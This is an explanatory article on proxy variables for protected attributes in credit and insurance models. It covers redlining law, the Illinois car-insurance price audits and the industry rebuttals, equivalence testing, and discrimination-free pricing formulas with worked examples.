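# Proxy Variables for Race and Other Protected Attributes in Credit and Insurance Models

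## Proxy variables in credit scoring and insurance pricing

In lending and insurance, a proxy variable is a permitted model input that carries information about a legally protected characteristic. Postcode is the standard example. Even a lender that never asks about race knows its applicants' addresses, which reveal a good deal about race in areas where neighbourhoods are racially divided. Credit history, occupation and shopping habits can do the same to varying degrees. Companies use most of these inputs for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is hard for regulators to tell a legitimate predictor from one that stands in for a protected characteristic.

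Lenders and insurers both depend on predictions about individuals. A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan as agreed, and lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Insurers base a premium on the amount they expect to pay out in claims, then add expenses and profit. For example, a driver with a one-in-twenty chance of a $6,000 claim this year has an expected cost of $300. Insurers traditionally used such estimates to make two separate decisions: whether to accept a customer (underwriting) and what price to charge (rating). In *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, the law professor Schwarcz (2020) writes that this distinction has blurred because underwriters now sort customers into dozens or even hundreds of price tiers.

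The usual tool for either prediction is a regression. An analyst gathers records of past borrowers or policyholders and their outcomes. A computer then finds a weight for each input, such as income or number of missed payments, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to those outcomes. The company applies the same weights to new applicants. This procedure does not distinguish inputs that cause losses from inputs that are only correlated with them. Machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more flexible formula, but they do not make this distinction either.

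A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids a lender or insurer to discriminate. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a Stanford course book, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability as protected in the United States, though the exact list varies by statute. The Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, also protects families with children. State insurance laws vary more widely. Most states bar insurers from using race, ethnicity or national origin, but only some bar the use of sex or age in car insurance.

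### Why deleting race does not delete its influence

Suppose a town has two postcodes and two groups of drivers. Members of group A cost an insurer $600 a year on average and members of group B cost $400, wherever they live, so the postcode itself has no effect on claims. Group A makes up 80 per cent of drivers in the northern postcode and 20 per cent in the southern one. An insurer that removes group membership from its data and fits a regression on postcode will find an average cost of $560 in the north and $440 in the south, and charge those amounts. The whole $120 gap arises because more of the northern drivers belong to group A. Group B drivers in the north also bear part of group A's higher costs, paying $560 against an expected cost of $400. Economists call this omitted variable bias. When a regression leaves out a characteristic that predicts the outcome, any input correlated with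 that characteristic picks up part of its effect.

Deleting the postcode as well helps when a model has few inputs, but much less when it has many, because other data, alone or in combination, already contain the protected attribute. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi and colleagues (2011) described this kind of discrimination as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. They pointed out that the encoding can be present without anyone knowing.

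Features that each correlate weakly with a protected attribute can together predict it accurately. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's sex. A browsing history contains many such features. If two equally large groups differ on each of k independent, normally distributed features by d standard deviations, the best possible guess about a person's group is right with probability Φ(d√k/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d at 0.2, one feature gives 54 per cent accuracy, twenty-five give 69, a hundred give 84 and four hundred give 98. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so accuracy climbs more slowly than this as features are added.

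Even a linear regression, whose weights anyone can read, can contain a proxy for race. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) tested one with 90 inputs. The input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. Exempting any one variable from scrutiny made little difference, because the others still formed a proxy nearly as strong.

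Lenders tend to look for proxies one variable at a time. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, describes current practice as a mixture of judgement and ad hoc statistics, with some institutions keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables. Lenders usually remove a variable that a reviewer flags, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Reviewing variables one at a time can miss combinations that reveal group membership, and a simple correlation can miss even a single revealing variable. For example, a yes-or-no field might be "yes" for a few members of a group and for nobody else. Its overall correlation with the group is low, yet every "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can treat those people differently.

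### Redlining, stand-ins and unevenly spread predictors

A variable can correlate with membership in a protected group for different reasons. The oldest is that someone chose the variable to exclude the group.

Redlining is the classic case. In the mid-twentieth century, as laws began to forbid banks and insurers to discriminate by race, many instead refused to serve areas where most residents were Black. Insurers claimed that race had nothing to do with it, though insurance textbooks of the 1950s had told underwriters to find out an applicant's race. Congress responded in 1968 with the Fair Housing Act and with support for state-backed insurers of last resort. Disputes continued for decades. In 2000, the insurer Nationwide settled a lawsuit over claims that it had systematically denied home insurance in mostly minority parts of Richmond, Virginia (Cornelissen and Palmeira, 2025, *From Redlined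 Maps to Algorithms, Price Discrimination, and Bluelining*).

A variable can also act as a proxy without anyone intending it, when it predicts losses only because it tracks the group. In slides for state insurance legislators titled *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) used the example of a car insurer whose algorithm considers whether a customer shops at a men's clothing store. These purchases help predict claims because the customer is probably a man and men and women differ in their claims, not because buying clothes causes collisions. An analyst can test for this by adding sex to the regression. If the weight on clothing purchases then falls to zero, the purchases were only standing in for sex.

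Other variables predict losses in their own right but are distributed unevenly across groups. Missed payments are the leading example in credit, and the best evidence on them is old but unusually direct. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the Federal Reserve linked the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data held by the Social Security Administration, built its own scoring model, and then re-estimated that model on people of a single race. An input that worked solely as a proxy for race should lose most of its weight in such a sample, where race does not vary, but scores hardly changed. The Federal Reserve concluded that none of the model's inputs served to any substantive degree as a proxy for race or ethnicity.

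Black borrowers nevertheless scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic white borrowers on the study's scale of 0 to 100. More than half of the gap arose because the Federal Reserve model scored people with thin files or serious derogatory marks separately, and Black borrowers were more often among them. Payment history accounted for 7.7 of the remaining 11 points. So a model can be free of racial proxies, in this sense, and still lead lenders to turn down far more applicants of one race than another. The finding covers only traditional credit-bureau records from 2003 and 2004, so scores that use newer kinds of data would need separate testing.

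The same study found that length of credit history predicted repayment partly because it tracked age. When the Federal Reserve's researchers re-estimated the model in an age-neutral way, scores rose for older people and fell for younger ones. But the variable also predicted repayment among people of similar age, so dropping it would have lost predictive information. The researchers suggested keeping it with the weight it received in the age-neutral model, which removed the age effect with less loss of accuracy than dropping the variable. Many disputed variables probably also predict outcomes partly as proxies for a protected attribute and partly independently of it.

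### Proxy discrimination and its legal neighbours

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the most useful definition of proxy discrimination for sorting these cases. A practice qualifies if it is neutral on its face, disproportionately harms a protected group, and is useful to the company "at least in part" because of that harm. Redlining qualifies because its purpose was to exclude Black customers. The clothing-store variable also qualifies, although no one planned the discrimination, because it would be worthless to the insurer if it did not separate men from women. Payment history does not qualify as long as it predicts default equally well within each race.

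A variable can be a proxy for one attribute but not another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts early death because members are more likely to have a family history of those cancers, so the insurer discriminates by proxy on genetic information. Most of the customers charged more are Black. But membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race, so Prince and Schwarcz treat the racial effect as ordinary unequal impact.

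Sharma reads the Federal Reserve's definition as requiring that a variable predict the outcome only through its link to the group, so length of credit history would not be a proxy for age. It could still be one under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because of the words "in part". Campaigners often use the term more loosely than either definition. Cornelissen and Palmeira, writing for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, say that charging more for home insurance because of a low credit score is a type of proxy discrimination, since Black and Hispanic homeowners tend to have weaker credit histories. That establishes unequal impact, but whether it is proxy discrimination in the stricter sense depends on why credit history predicts insurance claims, which is still disputed. Careful people may both pay their bills and look after their property. Or poorer customers may claim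 for small losses that richer ones would absorb, in which case the score is a proxy for income. Schwarcz thinks the weight of the evidence favours carefulness.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine learning makes unintended proxy discrimination almost inevitable when the forbidden attribute predicts the outcome and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease will always meet this condition. If the law denies an insurer the genetic test, visits to a support group's website will predict claims, and no amount of neutral data will make the gene irrelevant. Sex in car insurance meets the condition for now, because young women drive more carefully than young men on average and carefulness is hard to measure. Devices that record sudden stops could make proxies for sex much less valuable. The argument is strongest for traits like these and weaker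 for race in credit, where the Federal Reserve found no such proxies in the data it had. Prince and Schwarcz also concede that it is immensely difficult to work out which relationship holds inside a given model.

In American law, *disparate treatment* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, including by using a proxy chosen for that purpose. *Disparate impact*, which credit regulators have called the "effects test", means a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more heavily and lacks sufficient justification. Where a statute recognises disparate impact, the company must show a business necessity, and can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same end. *Indirect discrimination*, the British and European Union counterpart of disparate impact, means a neutral practice that puts a group at a disadvantage and is not a proportionate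 means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Redlining is therefore disparate treatment, while an unintended proxy can usually be challenged only as disparate impact, if the statute allows such claims at all. So intent matters a great deal, and a 2026 federal rule for American lenders depends on it. Rules of this kind are hard to apply to statistical pricing. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) observes that legislators and regulators wrote many of these rules to limit the discretion of human loan officers, and that the rules give little guidance on a price that a model computes from many factors.

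### Actuarial fairness

Insurance regulation in the United States grew out of concern about prices, whereas credit discrimination law is civil rights law and starts from a list of forbidden grounds. In the early twentieth century insurers set their rates jointly, and states that tolerated the practice wanted to prevent overcharging. Schwarcz explains that they borrowed the model of utility regulation and required that rates not be excessive, inadequate, or "unfairly discriminatory". Nearly all states adopted this formula after Congress confirmed their authority over insurance in the middle of the century.

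"Unfairly" has a technical meaning here. Under principles published in 1988 by the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is a sound estimate of the expected future costs of the risk that the customer transfers. This standard is called actuarial fairness. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) summarises it as a premium equal to the expected loss. It does not require equal average prices across groups. The argument for it is commercial as well as moral. If an insurer charges everybody the average, low-risk customers have reason to leave, the average cost of those who remain goes up, and the insurer has to raise the premium.

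A cost test catches some abuses. An insurer might raise prices in a neighbourhood because people there rarely shop around, a practice known as price optimisation, and claims data would not support the increase. But a proxy can pass the test. In the town with two postcodes, premiums of $560 and $440 exactly match the average cost in each postcode, so an actuary could defend both from the claims records, even though the entire difference comes from group membership.

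Most states forbid insurers to use race, even if it predicts claims. Schwarcz found in 2020 that regulators and courts applied these bans only to the open use of race and the intentional use of proxies for it. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that the state's law did not prohibit neutral practices because of their unequal effects. Insurers defend this position by arguing that almost any rating factor will correlate with some protected group, so liability for disparate impact would threaten risk-based pricing itself. Schwarcz grants that this concern has merit. As a compromise, he proposes allowing any factor that still predicts claims after controlling for the prohibited characteristics, which is essentially the test that the clothing-store variable fails.

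That test requires data that insurers mostly lack. They do not routinely record their customers' race, and some states prohibit them from doing so. Outside researchers have had to estimate race from names and addresses, or compare premiums across neighbourhoods.

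## Illinois: car insurance prices by ZIP code

A fair comparison of neighbourhoods requires data on both what insurers charge and what they pay out in each place. Commercial data firms sell the prices, but payouts are much harder to get because insurers treat them as trade secrets and few states collect them by ZIP code. *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, which the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published with the magazine Consumer Reports in April 2017, was the first study to combine the two across several states. The reporters asked every state for payouts by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them.

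Illinois had the widest gaps of the four states and unusually light regulation. In 2017 it was the only state with no law against excessive or unfairly discriminatory car insurance rates, although it forbade charging a customer more because of race. The state stopped approving rates in advance in 1969. Insurers soon divided Chicago into four rating territories, each with its own price factor, and premiums in Black neighbourhoods rose. The head of a brokers' association called the result "a surtax on blackness". Legislators could not agree on a new rating law and let the old one expire. In 1972 they required each company to use a single territory for all of Chicago when pricing bodily injury cover, but property damage rates could still vary within the city.

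### One driver, 34 insurers

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* compares insurance quotes for the same driver across ZIP codes. She is a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Only her location changes, so any difference among one company's quotes must come from where she lives. The Illinois data contain her quotes from 34 companies in 923 ZIP codes for liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage that a driver causes to others.

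The reporters measured risk by dividing the liability claims that all insurers paid in a ZIP code from 2012 to 2014 by the number of insured cars. They counted a ZIP code as minority if more than half of its residents were not white. For each company, they fitted two smooth curves of premium against this average loss, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the others, and compared the premiums at similar levels of loss. Of the 34 companies, 33 charged at least 10 per cent more in minority ZIP codes. The exception, a subsidiary of USAA, charged 9 per cent more.

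Insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority part of Chicago, and $216 in largely white Lake View. Geico Casualty still quoted the teacher more in East Garfield Park ($409) than in Lake View ($338). This pair is not typical of the city. When ProPublica analysed Chicago separately, only eight companies had gaps above 10 per cent, and State Farm, whose statewide gap was 19 per cent, had none. Many companies charged high prices throughout Chicago, whatever the local risk, and a third of the state's minority neighbourhoods are there.

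### The insurers' objection

Insurers replied that the reporters had compared premiums and losses for different sets of drivers. Lynch (2017), chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, pointed out in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* that average loss depends on everyone who drives in a ZIP code, while the premium was for one hypothetical teacher. Suppose that people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and those who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in the white ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in the minority ZIP code drives 5,000. An insurer that would charge a 10,000-mile driver $200 in either place treats the two areas identically, but the ratio of that premium to average loss is 1 in the white ZIP code and 2 in the minority one.

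Lynch added that a company's own losses can differ from the state average, and that the loss data mostly ignored how much coverage people had bought. The journalists replied in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) that they had found similar results for more than 40 driver profiles. This does not rebut the mileage example, because they compared every profile with the same average losses.

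The mix of drivers could bias the result either way. If people in minority areas drive less or buy less cover, average losses there will be low and a standard policy will look overpriced. If they have worse driving records, the method will understate the gap. Figures from Missouri suggest the second bias, at least in that state. In ZIP codes where over 80 per cent of residents were minorities, insurers classed 38 per cent of the cars they covered as higher-risk, compared with 25 per cent in ZIP codes where under 20 per cent of residents were minorities (Missouri Department of Insurance, *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, 2018).

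The best reply to the objection about companies' own losses came from California, where Nationwide disclosed its losses in a 2015 filing. Those losses correlated with the state's figures at only 0.43, so the objection has some force. But when ProPublica used them instead of the state's figures, the price gap at Nationwide's Allied subsidiary rose from 14 to 21 per cent. California's regulator later found that Nationwide and USAA had miscalculated rates for some minority ZIP codes and made them refile, according to Consumer Reports' *CU letter to California Department of Insurance Regarding Disparate Auto Insurance Pricing*. Neither case establishes what happened in Illinois, where the companies' own losses remain private.

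The industry prefers to compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. If insurers overcharge a neighbourhood, its loss ratio should be low. Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, presented Illinois figures from APCIA, an insurers' association. In Chicago the ratio was 55.0 per cent in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8 per cent in others. In the rest of the state it was 57.2 and 58.5 per cent. Per dollar of claims, minority neighbourhoods therefore paid about 2 per cent less than others inside the city and about 2 per cent more outside it, well below the gap of 10 per cent or more that the reporters found. The Missouri Department of Insurance reported a ratio of 70.1 per cent in the state's most heavily minority ZIP codes and 62.5 per cent in those with the fewest minority residents, and wrote that the journalists "got the analysis entirely wrong".

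Both sets of findings could be right, because loss ratios show whether insurers make more money from minority neighbourhoods, while the teacher's quotes show whether a careful driver pays more for living in one. In the town with two postcodes, for example, premiums matched claims in each postcode as a whole, but the cheaper group of drivers in the north still paid more than they cost insurers.

Missouri's analysts also tested whether territories drawn purely on the risk of a place would avoid the racial pattern. They predicted each ZIP code's claim frequency from the age, sex, economic circumstances and risk class of its drivers, and treated the unexplained remainder as the risk of the place. A computer then grouped nearby ZIP codes with similar remainders into 33 artificial territories. Estimated risk was still higher where more minorities lived, probably because those areas have denser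 traffic, and the Missouri Department of Insurance concluded that any such method would divide drivers substantially by race. But minority share accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in estimated risk across the artificial territories, compared with 70 per cent of the variation in insurers' actual territory factors across ZIP codes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with insurers' territories sorting drivers by race more than the risk of the place explains.

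### The price gap after accounting for risk

In May 2026 the statisticians Huang and Hooker reanalysed the Illinois quotes in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* to show how a regulator could audit a pricing formula. The raw average quote was $482 in the 104 majority-minority ZIP codes, 35 per cent higher than the $356 average in the others, while average losses were only 12 per cent higher.

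Their main test is for conditional demographic parity, which means equal average prices across groups after accounting for accepted risk factors. For each company separately, they fitted the regression

log(premium) = a + b × minority + c × log(average loss) + d × Chicago + remainder

where "minority" is 1 for a majority-minority ZIP code and 0 for any other, and "Chicago" is 1 inside the city. The number of interest is b. Because the regression uses logarithms, the company charges e^b times as much in minority ZIP codes as in others with the same average loss and the same Chicago status. State Farm's b was 0.222, which makes its prices about 25 per cent higher, or $92 on the overall average premium of $370. Across the 34 companies the gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year.

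State Farm had no gap within Chicago in the 2017 analysis, so its $92 presumably comes from minority ZIP codes elsewhere in Illinois. The regression also doesn't answer Lynch's objection, because Huang and Hooker used the same state loss figures. If those figures only roughly track a company's own risk, the regression will adjust for only part of any real difference in risk, and b will include the rest.

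The auditor must then decide whether a gap is acceptable. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that no gap exists and leaves the regulator to prove otherwise. A company with little data can pass simply because nobody can prove anything, while in a very large dataset even a gap of a few cents counts as a violation. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, which starts by assuming that the gap is too large. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance and calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap. There are three possible verdicts:

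- **Pass:** the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval lies outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval straddles the limit.

Suppose the tolerance is $18. An estimated gap of $5, with an interval from $1 to $9, is statistically significant but passes because the whole interval is below $18. An estimated gap of $15, with an interval from −$10 to $40, is not significant, but it does not pass because the interval extends above $18. The company would then have to supply more data. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company, which controls the pricing formula and has the best evidence about it.

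Huang and Hooker required each company to meet two limits. The gap could be no more than 5 per cent of the average premium ($18.51), a figure from a draft Colorado rule, and the price ratio had to be between 0.8 and 1.25, a range based on employment discrimination law. All 34 companies failed. The stricter 5 per cent limit accounted for most of the failures, according to a recount from the confidence intervals in their results.

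| Largest gap allowed | Fail | Insufficient information | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 per cent (a ratio of 1.25) | 9 | 8 | 17 |

The result holds even if the 5 per cent limit is doubled. But half the companies would pass if a regulator applied only the ratio, so the choice of tolerance matters as much as the statistics.

### Why fixed price formulas break the usual standard errors

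A confidence interval depends on a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The usual formula treats the part of each price that the regression's inputs do not explain as random noise of the same average size everywhere. An insurer's quotes contain no random noise, because the same driver at the same address gets the same price every time.

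The remainder is the mismatch between the insurer's complicated formula and the auditor's simple one, and it can be larger in some places than in others. For example, if a company puts many minority ZIP codes in territories with unusual price factors, the auditor's regression may fit worst in those ZIP codes. The usual standard error for b will then be wrong, and the auditor cannot know in advance whether it is too large or too small.

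The usual formula for the variance of the estimates is s²(X′X)⁻¹, where X is the table of inputs and s² is the average squared remainder. The replacement is (X′X)⁻¹(Σ xᵢxᵢ′rᵢ²)(X′X)⁻¹, which uses the inputs xᵢ and squared remainder rᵢ² of each ZIP code i. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator and have long used it for data with uneven noise. Huang and Hooker used a version that gives extra weight to the remainders of ZIP codes with unusual inputs. The corrected standard errors ranged from 31 per cent smaller than the usual ones to 78 per cent larger, and for 14 companies the difference exceeded 15 per cent. No verdict changed, because the gaps being tested were so large.

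The correction still treats ZIP codes as independent draws. But an insurer applies one territory factor to many neighbouring ZIP codes, so a hundred ZIP codes may reflect far fewer than a hundred separate pricing decisions, and the published intervals are probably too narrow. The 34 companies are not independent either, since they belong to 15 insurance groups and some sister companies have almost identical prices.

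### The coefficient-shift test

The price-gap test does not identify which variable is responsible for the gap. To find it, Huang and Hooker used a comparison that the economists Pope and Sydnor developed in 2011, along with a method for removing a proxy's effect. The auditor first regresses price on a suspected proxy and the accepted risk factors, leaving out the minority indicator. The auditor then adds the indicator and checks whether the proxy's coefficient changes. If it falls, the proxy had been capturing part of the minority effect, as the postcode did in the town with two groups of drivers.

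The public data contain only one candidate proxy, average loss. Adding the minority indicator to the regression for Metropolitan Property and Casualty reduced the weight on average loss by 12.5 per cent, from about 0.26 to 0.23. Auditors commonly test whether such a drop could be due to chance by treating the two weights as independent and adding their variances. This gave a standard error of 0.0245. The drop was only 1.3 times the standard error, too small to be statistically significant.

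But the two weights come from the same prices in the same ZIP codes, so they tend to rise and fall together. The variance of their difference is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the common method leaves out the covariance. This is like weighing the same people with and without shoes but treating them as two unrelated groups, so that the variation between people hides the effect of the shoes. With the covariance included, the standard error for Metropolitan fell to 0.0021, and the drop between the two weights was almost 16 times the standard error.

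The correction cut the standard error by 92 per cent on average. The test found a significant shift at all 34 companies with the correction and at none without it. Because a significant shift can be trivial, Huang and Hooker flagged a company only if the weight also changed by more than 10 per cent. Sixteen companies met both conditions, including three Geico companies, two Travelers companies and Allstate Indemnity. Huang and Hooker chose the 10 per cent threshold by judgement. A 5 per cent threshold would flag all 34 companies, and a 12 per cent threshold would flag only six.

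The jump from 0 to 16 flags is less informative than it looks, because the shift is tied to the price gap by simple algebra. The fall in the weight equals b multiplied by a number that measures how closely minority status follows average loss across ZIP codes. That number is about 0.09, judging by the published results, and is the same for every company because all 34 quoted prices in the same places. Any company with a price gap therefore also has a shift. Whether the shift exceeds 10 per cent depends on how strongly the company's prices follow average loss. USAA Casualty, with a gap of $35, gets a flag because its prices barely respond to average loss. State Farm has a larger gap, $92, but gets no flag because its prices respond more.

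A flag also means something different here than in the clothing-store example, where the regression predicts claims. Huang and Hooker regressed prices, and their suspected proxy is itself a record of claims, which makes it about the most legitimate rating factor an insurer could have. The example shows how to run the test but not which part of an insurer's formula produces the gap. A regulator with access to the companies' files could apply the same method to credit scores, occupations or territory factors.

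### What ZIP codes cannot show about individuals

The Illinois results compare prices between ZIP codes, not between Black and white drivers. A white teacher in East Garfield Park would get the same quote as a Black teacher next door. The average price gap between minority and white drivers depends on what share of each group lives in the higher-priced ZIP codes. Suppose a company charges $100 more in minority ZIP codes, where 70 per cent of minority drivers and 10 per cent of white drivers live. If the drivers are otherwise identical, minority drivers pay $60 more on average than white drivers.

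The true gap could also be wider than the one in the ZIP code figures, because the quotes are all for a teacher with excellent credit. They therefore exclude any effect of credit scores, which are lower on average for Black borrowers. The quotes are also offers to an imaginary customer, not premiums that anyone paid, and Huang and Hooker had to compare 2017 prices with losses from 2012 to 2014. They present the results as an illustration of their method rather than a definitive audit of any company.

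### A similar test for home insurance

*Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a Consumer Federation of America study, applied much the same design to home insurance nationwide. The researchers bought 216,151 quotes covering 32,978 ZIP codes, from about six of the largest insurers in each state. Each quote was for the same standard policy on a 20-year-old home that would cost $350,000 to rebuild and whose owner had average credit. The researchers classified each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group, even if that group was not a majority.

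The average premium was $3,184 in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones, raw gaps of 16 and 30 per cent. Among ZIP codes in the same state, the gaps were 12 and 9 per cent. The Hispanic gap shrank more because many Hispanic neighbourhoods are in expensive states such as Florida and Texas. Controlling for expected weather damage as well raised the gaps to 15 and 14 per cent. After the researchers also controlled for the age and density of housing and the frequency and size of claims, gaps of 10 per cent ($318) for Black ZIP codes and 11 per cent ($350) for Hispanic ones remained.

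These are national averages, and the gap varies widely between states. Before any adjustment for local risk, premiums in Black ZIP codes were 74 per cent higher than in white ones in Michigan, 10 per cent higher in Illinois and 32 per cent lower in North Carolina.

The study has claims data by ZIP code, but the researchers had to estimate missing figures statistically for 23 per cent of ZIP codes, according to a technical appendix from the Consumer Federation of America. The averages in the appendix also complicate the main result. Insurers paid claims on 7.9 per cent of policies in Black ZIP codes, at an average of $16,176, and on 5.5 per cent in white ones, at an average of $18,989. Together, these figures put the cost of claims per policy about 23 per cent higher in Black ZIP codes, more than the raw premium gap of 16 per cent. In Hispanic ZIP codes the cost was only about 3 per cent higher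 than in white ones, against a premium gap of 30 per cent, although five years of claims may be a poor guide to the risk of a major hurricane in Florida.

This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages and uses claims on real homes rather than the standard home. But it suggests that the 10 per cent gap for Black neighbourhoods could partly reflect differences in risk that the regression did not capture. Local claims figures are noisy, so adjusting for them removes only part of the real difference in risk. The Illinois results have the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that its method does not prove that a neighbourhood's racial make-up affects its premiums, and leaves it to insurers to explain the remaining gap.

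## Discrimination-free pricing: a formula for removing a proxy's effect

In the town with two postcodes, the postcode predicted claims only because it revealed group membership, so an insurer could drop it without losing any legitimate information. Most disputed variables are harder to deal with. A postcode may reveal a driver's race and also reflect the local traffic, so dropping it loses both kinds of information. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed keeping such variables and removing only their proxy effect, which reduces accuracy less than banning them. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, derived essentially the same procedure from probability theory and worked out how to keep an insurer's total income at the right level.

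The analyst first includes the protected attribute in the model, although this looks like what the law forbids. The regression can then estimate differences between groups separately, so the weight on postcode no longer absorbs them. Next, the insurer calculates each customer's expected cost as a member of each group and averages those figures using the same weights for everyone, so a customer's own group never affects the price. The Federal Reserve's age-neutral weight for length of credit history follows similar logic.

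### The three prices

Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims, x the inputs that the insurer may use and d the protected attribute. The *best-estimate price* is the expected cost given everything the insurer could know:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d]

It is the most accurate of the three prices, but it discriminates directly because it depends on d.

The *unawareness price* is what an insurer gets by leaving d out of the model. It equals

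μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(d | x) is the share of customers with inputs x who belong to group d. The insurer never calculates this sum and may not know any of the shares. But a regression of cost on x alone estimates the average cost of people with those inputs, and that average depends on which groups they belong to. The proxy enters the price through P(d | x).

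The *discrimination-free price* replaces these shares with fixed weights P*(d):

h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d)

P*(d) is usually group d's share of all the insurer's customers. Because these weights do not vary with x, a customer's postcode can no longer affect the price through its correlation with race.

In *What is fair?* (2024), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues point out that proxy discrimination affects the unawareness price only if the permitted inputs carry information about the protected attribute and the attribute still affects expected cost once the insurer knows those inputs. If a device in the car measured driving so well that sex no longer helped predict claims, the second condition would fail and all three prices would be the same.

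The formula also has a causal interpretation. If the analyst has measured every common cause of the inputs and the claims, h*(x) with the usual weights is the expected claims cost of a randomly chosen customer if their inputs were set to x and their group stayed the same. Lindholm and colleagues do not rely on this interpretation, because insurers can never observe everything that matters, such as a driver's state of mind.

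### A worked example with two areas

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers in area N and 100 in area S. In N, 90 belong to group A and 10 to group B. In S, 20 belong to group A and 80 to group B. Group A customers cost an average of $200 a year in N and $220 in S, while group B customers cost $300 in N and $320 in S. Living in S therefore adds $20 to a customer's expected annual cost, and belonging to group B adds $100.

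An insurer that ignores group membership will charge 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 300 = $210 in N and 0.2 × 220 + 0.8 × 320 = $300 in S. The discrimination-free price gives group A a weight of 0.55 in both areas, because 110 of the 200 customers belong to it. This makes the price 0.55 × 200 + 0.45 × 300 = $245 in N and 0.55 × 220 + 0.45 × 320 = $265 in S. The gap between the areas falls from $90 to $20, which removes the $70 proxy effect and leaves the true effect of living in S.

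The table compares these prices with the best estimate and with a single price for both areas. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between what customers pay and their own expected cost. All figures are in dollars.

| Pricing rule | Price in N | Price in S | Group A average | Group B average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 200 (A), 300 (B) | 220 (A), 320 (B) | 204 | 318 | 0 |
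| Unawareness | 210 | 300 | 226 | 290 | 35 |
| Discrimination-free | 245 | 265 | 249 | 263 | 50 |
| Area not used | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 57 |

All four rules bring in the $51,000 that the customers are expected to cost, because the difference between the groups is the same in both areas. When that difference varies by area, the discrimination-free prices can add up to too much or too little. Lindholm and colleagues give an example from health insurance in which women claim more often than men and are also more likely to smoke. Ignoring sex gives expected claims of 0.229 per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70 per cent of the apparent effect of smoking came from sex. But these figures give a total of 110.8 claims, and the insurer had 112. It can make up the shortfall by raising every price by the same amount or the same percentage,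 or by increasing the weight on women from 44.8 to 48.3 per cent.

If most smokers were men instead, ignoring sex would make smoking look less costly than it is, because men claim less. Removing the proxy effect would then raise the price for smokers. The formula isolates the effect of smoking, so it can raise or lower smokers' prices depending on which sex smokes more.

The same procedure works with any type of model. Lindholm and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 simulated health insurance customers, in which 80 per cent of the smokers were women. Without data on sex, the networks predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers. Including sex and then averaging the predictions over it removed this effect. They repeated the test with a deliberately crude generalised linear model, the standard type of regression for setting insurance rates. Its prices were inaccurate, but the version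 without data on sex still used smoking as a proxy for sex, and averaging still removed the effect.

### The need for data on race

To fit μ(x, d), an analyst must know the protected attribute of the people in the training data. Insurers mostly lack this information for race, and federal rules limit what American lenders may ask. Lindholm and colleagues concede that many customers would find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive and that some would not answer truthfully. Once the model is fitted, though, the insurer can quote a price to a new customer without knowing the customer's group.

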